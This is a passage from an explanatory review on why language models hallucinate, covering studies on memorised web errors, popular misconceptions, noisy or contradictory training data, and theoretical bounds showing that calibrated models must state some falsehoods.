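OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In the entry for 7 June 2025, it announced a more natural voice for paying users and listed known limitations, including rare hallucinations that produce "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". OpenAI described these as persisting, so they had begun before the update, and said it was investigating.

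The entry does not state what causes the sounds or how often they occur, or describe the audio OpenAI trained the model on. Later entries about voice, from July to September 2025 and September and October 2026, announce wider access, better quality and new voices, but do not explain the sounds or announce a fix. Inherited advertising is a plausible explanation, since podcasts and broadcasts contain many adverts and a lot of background music, and a model trained to predict such audio could reproduce both. But the evidence is far weaker than for Whisper, because no one has published a collection of these sounds or a measurement of how often they occur. "Resembling ads" could also describe anything from a copied advert to an invented one in the same style.

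In *Voice System Issues on Desktop (Glitches, Random Phrases, and Unnatural Speech)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that voice mode inserted "Thanks for watching the video" and other phrases "that I never said". If the phrase appeared in the transcript of the user's own speech, it probably came from the speech recognition, not the voice that reads out the answers. Burke and Schellmann report that some versions of ChatGPT include Whisper, and a pause in the conversation would be enough to trigger the phrase.

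## Can false statements be traced to errors in the training text?

A subtitle credit in a Whisper transcript is easy to trace to the web, but an invented birthday or a wrong university has no obvious source. Researchers look for the source of such statements by working backwards from the output to the training text. They have traced one nonsense phrase fairly convincingly, but have had much less success with hallucinations in general.

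### A scanning error that became a technical term

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scientific papers, but no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, an article for The Conversation, trace it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its pages in two columns. In one paper, from 1959, the left column mentions a "vegetative cell wall", and the words "electron microscopy" appear opposite in the right column. When software later converted the scanned pages to text, it read across the columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

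The phrase turned up again in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This time it was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, and apparently unrelated to the earlier error. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. A reader commented on Languagehat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* that many of the papers give the abbreviation SEM beside the phrase, which fits "scanning" but not "vegetative".

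By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022, in a paper that Springer Nature has since retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then pointed to the 1959 paper. He speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase from the bad scan and used it in text that other authors copied. When the phrase appeared in a 2024 Elsevier paper, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

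Snoswell and colleagues tested the first half of Magazinov's idea. They gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced the error. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

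This is good evidence that GPT-3's training text contained the phrase, because the words make so little sense together that a model would hardly rank them first otherwise. It is weaker evidence about which source the phrase came from. Snoswell and colleagues call Common Crawl the "most likely vector", and Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could make the link only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had other sources too. GPT-2's failure doesn't settle which source contained the phrase, because larger models memorise more and GPT-3 is over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so the phrase might have been in GPT-2's training text without GPT-2 memorising it.

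The second half of Magazinov's idea, that models then spread the phrase to new papers, is still a guess. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, and the one the chemist noticed came out before ChatGPT. Either AI writing or more mistranslation could explain the growing number of papers in the 2020s. The tests used the passages most likely to bring out a memorised error, so they don't show that a chatbot would suggest the technique to someone who asked how to examine a bacterium.

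Even so, this is probably the clearest case of a web artefact becoming a false statement in a text model's output. It may not be typical, because the phrase is so odd that people noticed it and could search for it. As Freethink points out, the method only works for errors that someone already knows about. A misread date in a scanned biography would be harder to notice because it would look like any other date.

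### Repeating popular misconceptions

Many false statements are on the web because people believe them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because the answer is likely in its training text. The paper tested models on 817 questions that some people would get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3 given instructions that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

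Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Some errors occur because a model has not learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A larger model fits the text better and should make fewer of these errors. But if a myth is the most likely answer to a question based on that text, a model that fits the text better is more likely to repeat it.

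The way they built the test could also have produced part of the pattern. They chose 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which was bound to lower its score. They also counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favours small models that say very little. (The mirror answer is an example.)

However, the GPT-Neo/J models, which Lin and colleagues had not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers were impossible, although no model did significantly better than guessing. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation therefore seems the best explanation for many of the false answers. But this is an inference from how the models answered, since the researchers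 did not search the training text for the myths.

The trend did not hold in the later results that *TruthfulQA* includes for newer models, among them InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better, and truthfulness now rose slowly with size, though all of them scored well below humans. The myths were still on the web, so a model can apparently learn to stop repeating a myth that remains in its training text.

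Later training does not always have this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after training on example answers and human preferences. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 25% on average, and training on the example answers accounted for most of the fall.

### Searching the corpus for the error

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training text for the sources of hallucinations. To collect hallucinations, they first gave 10,923 prompts in nine domains to 14 models from the GPT, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and other families, which produced about 150,000 answers. Software split each answer into separate claims and checked them against a chosen reference source, such as the official index of Python packages (ready-made code that programs can import). A language model did the checking for summaries, simplified texts and historical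 meetings, and it agreed with human annotators on 83% to 92% of a sample.

The table gives the average share of claims that failed the check, counting only prompts that the model answered.

| Task | GPT-4 | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 3% | 9% |
| Write code that uses packages | 4% | 6% |
| Simplify a text | 5% | 14% |
| Write a biography | 13% | 62% |
| Find references for a false claim | 33% | 75% |
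| Count and list items, such as planets containing a given letter | 63% | 87% |
| List more items than exist | 65% | 85% |
| Answer yes/no questions and justify the answer | 86% | 87% |

The prompts in the ninth domain were about a "famous meeting" between two people whose lives did not overlap. Mistral 7B responded as if the meeting had happened 68% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never did.

The highest rates come from puzzles and trick questions, such as whether 8089 is a prime number, and clutter in web text seems unlikely to cause those errors. The models are also old, but at least one of the problems persists in newer ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%.

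Ravichander and colleagues then sorted hallucinations by what the training text contained:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was there.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was there, or a correct one that is misleading out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there, and the model over-generalised.

An error can belong to both of the first two types. For example, a corpus may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya. For tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a supplied text, they also looked at whether the model misread that text.

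| Kind of error | What they found |
|---|---|
| Invented packages (8 models) | 38% to 72% of the names occur in the corpus searched |
| Senators given the wrong university (6 models) | The correct university is commonly in the corpus |
| Imaginary historical meetings (3 models) | The two names rarely occur in the same document |
| Errors in summaries (100 claims) | 83% misread the article, 17% added an outside fact |
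| Errors in simplified texts (49 checkable terms) | 65% of the terms occur in the corpus |

Researchers examined facts that OLMo added to summaries but that were not in the text being summarized. For each fact that could have had a source, they read ten relevant training documents. They found no support for any of these facts.

So the cause seems to vary by domain. No false source is needed to explain the imaginary meetings, because the prompt supplies the false idea. Most of the errors in summaries also have a simpler explanation than bad training text, since the model was given the correct information. Only the invented packages, and perhaps the simplified texts, seem to point to the training text as a cause.

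### Where the invented packages came from

Of the 367 package names the eight models invented, 176 (48%) occurred in the corpus searched, counting a name once for each model that invented it. Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five packages from each model to see why. Some names belonged to a file inside somebody's own project, which only that project's code could import. Others were classes or functions within a real package, packages that had gone out of use, or names from programs in another language. Some were real packages that the index listed under a different name.

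None of these is really an error in the training text. A tutorial that imports "my_class" from the reader's own folder is correct, and the mistake comes when a model treats that name as a public package. A filter for false statements, adverts and menus would not remove the tutorial.

Sometimes the model may not have made a mistake. One of the names counted as invented, "rest_framework", is the correct import for a web toolkit that the package index lists as "djangorestframework". The check looks for the imported name in the index, so it can count working code as a hallucination.

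The search has further weaknesses. Of the eight models, only OLMo had published training text, a corpus called Dolma. For the Llama models, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4 instead, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. A match in one of these shows that the name was on the web, but not that the model trained on that page. A failed search shows even less, because GPT-4 almost certainly trained on far more text than OpenWebText contains. OLMo, the one model they could check properly, had the lowest share of matches (28 of 73 names, or 38%). The highest share, 72% for Llama 3 70B, is based on only 29 names.

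Some matches could also be coincidences. The examples from Llama 2 13B include "container", an ordinary English word that would appear in any large collection of web text. The paper doesn't report how often similar names that no model had invented appear, so we can't judge whether 48% is high.

### When the correct fact was there

The senator errors have a different difficulty. The researchers counted the correct fact as present if the corpus held a Wikipedia article with the senator's real university. Such articles are common in web corpora, so this will be true of most senators, whatever caused the error. A single copy is also enough, even though a model may well fail to learn something it meets only once. (A later section deals with such facts.)

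Knowing the fact would not be enough to answer the question either. One prompt asked whether any senator for Kentucky had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and Mixtral named John Breckinridge. The correct answer is "no", and to reach it a model has to check every senator the state has had.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this gap between knowing a fact and using it. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. When the two names were the only options, GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of questions. In many cases, a model that chose the wrong scientist answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

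Their explanation is that a common association in the training text can override a rarer one. They give the example of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", where the choice is between Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model may answer Einstein because so much text links him to relativity. In simplified form, their result is:

P(tempting answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ f(tempting association) / f(correct association)

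Here f is how often each association occurs in pretraining, and ≳ means "at least roughly". The inequality depends on the assumption that the prompt does not shift the model towards either candidate. Given that assumption, we would expect the model to produce the more frequent association, so the formula describes the proposed mechanism more than it proves it. If the mechanism is right, some hallucinations come from entirely accurate parts of the training text.

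### What a match can prove

Newer tools such as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) make searching much easier. *OLMoTrace* finds the longest word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of its training text, then ranks the documents that contain them. Because the OLMo models' training text is public, the tool can search it directly rather than use a stand-in corpus. It seems well suited to checking hallucinations, but the two papers below that use it had other aims.

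*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Little of the text matched the corpus. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself. If hallucinations follow the same pattern, a search might find the stock phrases around a false claim but not the claim itself.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well search methods find the source of a piece of code after someone has changed the names of its variables and functions. Each changed name breaks an exact match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. If a model reworded a false sentence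 from its training text, the source would presumably be just as hard to find.

There is also a difference between finding a matching document and finding a cause. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for estimating how training examples affect a model, defines "fact tracing" as identifying the examples that cause a model to state a fact. For a training document d, the effect we want to know is:

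effect of d = P(statement | trained with d) − P(statement | trained without d)

A search finds d but does not measure either probability. If a false claim appears in 500 documents, removing one of them may change nothing. Even removing every exact copy may not be enough. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted every exact copy of certain passages from a training corpus, and models trained without those copies still completed many of the passages. A search of the original corpus would have found a perfect match for each one they deleted.

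Failing to find a false claim in the training text doesn't rule out the text as its source. The claim might appear there in other words or another language, or the model might have combined two passages that are each correct. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that facts can be implicit in a corpus without appearing in the same form as in a model's output.

Noise could also cause errors without containing any false statements. Suppose garbled pages and menus take up so much of the training that a model learns less about senators than it otherwise would, and it then gives the wrong university for one of them. Researchers searching the corpus would find the correct university but not the false claim, so they would classify the error as Type A. To detect this kind of harm, they have to train models on cleaner and noisier versions of the same text and compare how often the models are wrong.

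## Do models trained on noisier text state more falsehoods?

In experiments comparing models trained on cleaner and noisier data, the kind of noise has mattered more than the amount. Random gibberish does surprisingly little harm even in large quantities, while errors that always take the same form can lead a model to repeat the error instead of giving the correct answer. But few of these experiments count false statements. Most measure loss on clean text or scores on standard tests, and a model can do worse on either without stating more falsehoods.

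### Mismatched translations and unsupported replies

Translation researchers have deliberately produced hallucinations by corrupting training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained a German–English model with 42 million parameters on 160,000 sentence pairs. They then trained four more models, each on the same data plus a different set of 21,000 pairs in which the translation was unrelated to the original. Each set made up about 12% of its model's training data, and the sets differed only in what they repeated.

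The table shows how each model translated a German sentence about wanting to avoid an unpleasant situation in future.

| Mismatched pairs added | The model's translation |
|---|---|
| None | Correct |
| 21,000 originals, each with a different translation | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| 21,000 originals sharing 21 translations | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory…" |
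| 21 originals, each with 1,000 different translations | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades…" |
| 21 fixed pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | "that is what she said" |

In the last two rows, the German sentence was one of the 21 originals, so the model had trained on wrong translations of it. In the two rows above those, the added pairs did not contain the sentence, but the model still mistranslated it. These are single examples, and they show hallucination in the original sense used by translation researchers.

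The same researchers also found hallucinations in models trained without added noise. They estimated how much a model's translation of each sentence depended on having trained on that sentence, then compared the 100 most memorised sentences with 100 others. They tried putting each of 30 common words in front of every sentence. At least one word produced an unrelated translation for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others. The gap shrank to 8 versus 4 when they measured memorisation more crudely, by exact matches. Still, it seems that a translation model can hallucinate because it has memorised a correct sentence pair too rigidly.

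In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether datasets or models cause hallucination in dialogue. They examined three collections of conversations in which people were meant to base their replies on a supplied passage. Two linguists checked samples of about 200 replies and found that between 62% and 67% contained something the passage did not support. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on these collections, between 79% and 82% of its replies contained unsupported content.

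Dziri and colleagues counted any unsupported content as hallucination, even if it was true, so these figures don't mean that most of the human replies were false. More than half of the human cases were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. They also compared the training data with the models' output without changing the data, so the study cannot show how much the unsupported replies contributed to the models' hallucinations.

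It does show that training data alone does not determine how often a model gives unsupported replies. GPT-2 gave them at a higher rate than its training data on all three collections. A version called CTRL, which had extra tokens to steer it towards supported replies, gave unsupported replies 36% of the time on one collection, where the human rate was 62%. But 42% of CTRL's replies there were supported and unhelpful, mostly because it copied the passage without regard to the conversation. On the other two collections, CTRL only matched the human rate.

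### What random gibberish does to a language model

Random text is the easiest noise to add to pretraining data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was.

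Their explanation starts from the assumption that no ordinary text begins like gibberish. The training text is a mixture:

P_mix = α·P_noise + (1 − α)·P_clean

Here α is the share of noise. If a passage opens with ordinary words, it must have come from the clean part, so the correct prediction for its next token is the same as if the noise did not exist:

P_mix(next token | ordinary opening) = P_clean(next token | ordinary opening)

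A model with enough parameters can therefore learn to predict gibberish only when the preceding text is gibberish. The noise still takes up training time and some of the model's capacity, but the model does not learn anything wrong about ordinary text from it.

The effect on other tasks was also small. Across four text classification tests, average accuracy was 71.2% with clean training text and 71.3% with 20% noise. Ru and colleagues stress that noise can reduce accuracy without raising the loss much. Their best example is a model trained on random tokens drawn from a narrow range, which scored 69.8%, but the drop disappeared when they put a different classifier on the same model. None of these tests required the models to state facts.

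Much web clutter does not satisfy the assumption. The newsletter line in the lentil soup recipe follows ordinary text, so a model cannot treat it as part of a different kind of document.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested noise that a model cannot separate in this way. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on ordinary web text but put random tokens in place of some that the models were supposed to predict. When they replaced half of the prediction targets, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they describe as a modest increase.

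If a share e of the targets is random, a model that matched its training data perfectly would give each true token only 1 − e times its usual probability. Its penalty per token would then rise by −log(1 − e). The table compares this rise with the one Peng and Jin measured when they kept the number of training steps fixed.

| Share of targets replaced | Rise for a perfect learner | Measured rise |
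|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

So most of the rise comes from the model correctly learning that many of its targets are random. It seems to have learned the language almost as well as before, and some of the remaining gap is probably due to training on fewer clean targets.

Such a model could still write sensibly, depending on how the software chooses each token, as with GPT-2's unlikely tokens. The noise has half of the total probability, but it is spread over about 50,000 tokens, so each gets only about one chance in 100,000. The model would therefore produce gibberish only if the software sampled from all tokens. Peng and Jin measured only the loss, so this is an inference from their figures.

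### Why random errors cancel and consistent errors do not

Each training example changes the model's parameters slightly, in a direction that makes its target more likely. Peng and Jin compared these directions for clean and corrupted examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of clean examples averaged 0.52, while pairs that included a corrupted example averaged almost exactly 0.

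If 100 examples all change the model in the same direction, their combined effect is 100 times that of one example. If their directions are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel, and the combined effect is only about √100, or 10, times as large. So the more examples the training procedure averages over at each step, the more the clean ones outweigh the noisy ones. But with half the targets random, training failed at the normal batch size (the number of examples per step), and Peng and Jin had to make it twelve times larger.

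Consistent errors do not cancel in this way, because they also push in a common direction. Peng and Jin tested this with a program that sorts small pictures into ten classes. In one version, they replaced some labels with random wrong ones. In the other, they replaced some labels with the next class on the list, so every mislabelled picture of a given class got the same wrong label.

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with consistent errors |
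|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

Peng and Jin call the last result catastrophic, but in the rows above it, where up to a third of the labels were wrong, consistent errors did about as much damage as random ones. The collapse came when the wrong label was as common as the right one, at which point nothing in the data shows which is correct. Random errors do not reach that point so easily. If half the labels are wrong but split evenly among nine other classes, each wrong class has under 6% of the labels, against 50% for the right one.

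### Wrong answers in the training text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made a similar comparison with two text corpora. Each contained 5,000 mathematics problems, and each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. A model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training on the corpus with random errors, but only 35.5% after training on the one with false rules. Three smaller models showed gaps of 10 to 15 percentage points.

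This is one of the few experiments that count wrong answers, and the two corpora had the same proportion of errors. The gap could come from how varied the errors were, rather than from any tendency of the first model to favor true answers. If a model gives the correct answer a 50% probability and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors, each error gets about 4%, so software that always takes the most likely answer will choose the correct one. With a single false rule, the error also gets 50%, so the two answers are tied.

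To find out whether the models favoured the truth beyond this, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong form i))

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rules. Later models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters scored about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against the false rules. Training therefore produced a slight preference for truth over random errors, but none over consistent false rules.

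The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct. The correct solution came out slightly ahead of it, at 55.6%. Consistency may therefore not protect every error, though Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the exception.

When false solutions outnumbered correct ones, models usually rated the false solution in a pair as more likely. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose by replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the altered and original paragraphs did not favour the originals.

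On this evidence, many copies of a popular myth do more harm than the same number of scattered typing errors, because people repeat a myth in much the same form. The total number of errors matters less than how often one error appears compared with the correct answer to the same question. That might also be why GPT-3 picked up "vegetative electron microscopy" from so few sources. The correct sentence from the 1959 paper may hardly have appeared elsewhere in the training text, so there was little to outweigh the garbled version.

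Consistent falsehoods are also easy to teach in post-training. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025) further trained small assistant models on 11,265 questions and answers, with between 25% and 100% of the answers replaced. For some models the replacements were answers to other questions, and for others they were relevant but false. Another model then judged the trained models' replies to 2,018 test questions.

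With the unrelated answers, accuracy declined gradually from about 80% and reached zero only when every training answer was unrelated. With the contradictory answers, about 70% of the models' replies were false in the way their training answers were, and accuracy was only about 25% at high levels of contamination. More capable models learned to give false answers more readily. However, a few thousand examples can teach a model to answer falsely without erasing what it learned in pretraining. The experiment shows that models quickly learn a consistent pattern of falsehood, but errors in web text are less systematic.

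### How junk text crowds out facts

A model may also give a wrong answer because noise took up training that would otherwise have taught it the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this kind of effect in *Physics of Language Models*.

They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. They then estimated how many bits of this information each model had stored. A birth date in their data has 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

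Next they filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, hardly any of whom appeared more than once. Training took eight times as long, so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the amount of useful information the models stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. For a model with 10 million parameters, that would mean storing the details of about 10,000 people instead of roughly 200,000.

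Repeating the useful facts more often made up for most of the damage. With 300 exposures, the models stored a third as much as with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures they stored about three quarters as much. Models should therefore still learn facts that appear very often on the web, while junk should most reduce their knowledge of rare ones.

The effect again depended on the kind of junk. When the junk biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models lost nothing. This is probably because a model soon learns to predict 1,000 biographies well, and further copies then barely change its parameters. With 100 million people, nearly every biography is new. Nothing in the text shows that a person will never appear again, so each biography changes parameters that also store useful facts.

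This may also explain why source labels help. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. With 100 exposures, the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures it disappeared.

The models were given no explanation of the token, but facts that follow it come up again, so storing them lowers the loss later in training. Facts in unlabelled biographies almost never come up again, so the best a model can do is learn their general pattern, for example by treating every possible birth date as about equally likely. The token lets the model distinguish the two cases, much as it can recognise gibberish without a label.

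Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts and did not count false statements, but a base model that is missing a fact will usually state a wrong one. Given "Anya Briar Forger was born on", it will write some date whether or not it has stored the right one. An assistant might instead have learned to say that it doesn't know.

Allen-Zhu and Li's junk text also differs from most page clutter. Cookie notices, menus and "follow us" lines repeat the same wording across many pages, so they are more like the repeated biographies of 1,000 people, which did no harm. Harmful junk is full of details that never recur, and their example is the serial number of a random product. If the result carries over to real web text, a catalogue of accurate product codes could reduce a model's knowledge more than a footer that appears on a million pages. The effect might be weaker in practice, though, because a product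 page looks quite different from a biography, and that difference partly serves as a label.

### Training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models that had already been post-trained, pretrained them further on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets from Twitter (now X), and then briefly trained them on example instructions. They defined junk tweets in two ways. The first definition covered short, very popular tweets, which they compared with long tweets that had no likes, replies or reposts. For the second, another language model picked out tweets with superficial topics or an attention-seeking style.

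The clearest results come from Llama 3 8B under the first definition of junk. On school science questions that it answered after writing out its reasoning, the model scored 77.2% before training on tweets, 72.1% after training on the comparison tweets, and 57.2% after training on the junk. On one test of finding common words in a long text, it scored 83.7% after training on the comparison tweets and 52.3% after training on the junk. The drops were smaller under the second definition, and the drop on the science questions disappeared when a fifth of the tweets were good ones.

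The lower scores may reflect skipped reasoning rather than lost knowledge or learned falsehoods. Xing and colleagues found that the junk-trained model had answered without reasoning first in 84% of its failures on the science questions. The gap between models trained on junk tweets and comparison tweets was 14.9 points when the researchers asked for reasoning, but 4.6 points when they asked for only an answer. The junk-trained model may have learned to write short texts because it had just trained on thousands of them. Length is not the whole explanation, however, since training on tweets selected only for popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points.

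The damage was hard to undo. Even after the researchers trained the model on ten times as many example instructions as before, its science score remained 17.3 points below the original. The study is good evidence that a small amount of unsuitable text late in training can harm a model. But it measured test accuracy, reasoning, safety and personality questionnaires, not how often the model stated falsehoods. It is also weak evidence about the effect of adverts and menus mixed into trillions of tokens from the start of training.

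### Preparing a model for noisy text

Developers usually remove noise from the training text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead prepared the model by briefly training it on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining.

The researchers generated the sequences with 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which are programs that keep a running summary of earlier tokens and use it to choose the next one. The networks had random settings and no training, so their output looks like gibberish. But each token depends on the ones before it, and a model can learn those patterns. The researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters on 65 million of these tokens, and then on web text from C4 in which they had replaced up to 15% of the passages with random tokens.

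At 15% noise, the prepared model needed 49% fewer tokens of web text to reach the same loss as a model without the extra stage. Starting with completely random tokens, or with sequences that kept only the patterns among two or three neighbouring tokens, gave almost no benefit. An equally short extra stage of ordinary C4 text helped only slightly. The benefit seems to come from learning to use longer patterns.

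Guo and colleagues also found that models without the extra stage increasingly used earlier random tokens to predict later ones, which is useless because random tokens are unpredictable. Models given the extra stage did this even more at first, but soon did it less. The researchers conclude that the extra stage changes how a model learns once it encounters noise, rather than teaching it to ignore noise.

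Part of the gain does not depend on noise. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the extra stage lowered the billion-parameter model's perplexity from 113.7 to 76.5 when the web text had no added noise, and from 159.7 to 94.2 with 15% noise. The gain for smaller models did grow with the noise, and the method also helped more on a naturally noisy part of the FineWeb corpus than on a cleaner part. However, the training runs were short, at about 1.6 billion tokens of web text for the largest model.

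The researchers did not test whether the prepared models stated fewer falsehoods. They also used only unsystematic artificial noise, made of random or shuffled tokens. A myth that thousands of pages repeat is the kind of regular pattern a model is supposed to learn, so there is no obvious reason for this method to protect against it.

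## Would a model trained on error-free text still hallucinate?

None of the experiments so far removed every error from a model's training text, and nobody could do so with real web text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) addresses the question theoretically by assuming a training text in which every statement is true. It proves that a model fitted well to this text would still generate falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear in the text exactly once.

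### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala use the term "arbitrary" for facts such as a particular woman having had a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should assign some probability to sentences like this, because people often post them. But if the model writes one with a new name, café and day, the sentence will almost certainly be false, and the model could not have learned whether it was true from any amount of other text. The theorem does not apply to systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

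To work out how often a model should write something new, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 50/1,000, or 5%. This is because a record crossed out at random has a 5% chance of being the only one of its species, and the next butterfly is in nearly the same position as the one crossed out.

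For training text, the same fraction is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If it is 5%, about 5% of any further text from the same source would state facts that the training text lacks. A model whose probabilities match the source must therefore spend about 5% of its output on statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 5% will be false. The bound is roughly:

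hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the source. The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones.

The theorem uses the singletons only to show how many facts are missing from the training text. It does not assume that models get the singletons themselves wrong, though real models often do fail to learn a fact that appears only once. A model could memorise every singleton and still invent the missing facts.

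Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about someone's lunch might contain facts that appear only once in the training data, in which case about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches would be false. Titles of books and articles appear repeatedly, in catalogues, CVs and other people's bibliographies, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, so they must have some other cause.

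Even a text the size of the web contains facts that appear only once, because many public documents, such as the minutes of meetings, contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

### Judging statements instead of writing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover prompts, answers of "I don't know" and errors other than missing facts. To do this, they related writing statements to a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels statements as valid or erroneous. Half the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be all valid, and the other half are errors, each equally likely to be chosen.

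Any language model can do this task. We look up the probability it assigns to a statement, and count the statement as valid if the probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, without prompts:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's output that is erroneous.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid questions the model gets wrong.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, counting only plausible ones.
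- **δ** compares the statements above the threshold, which is 1/|E|. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

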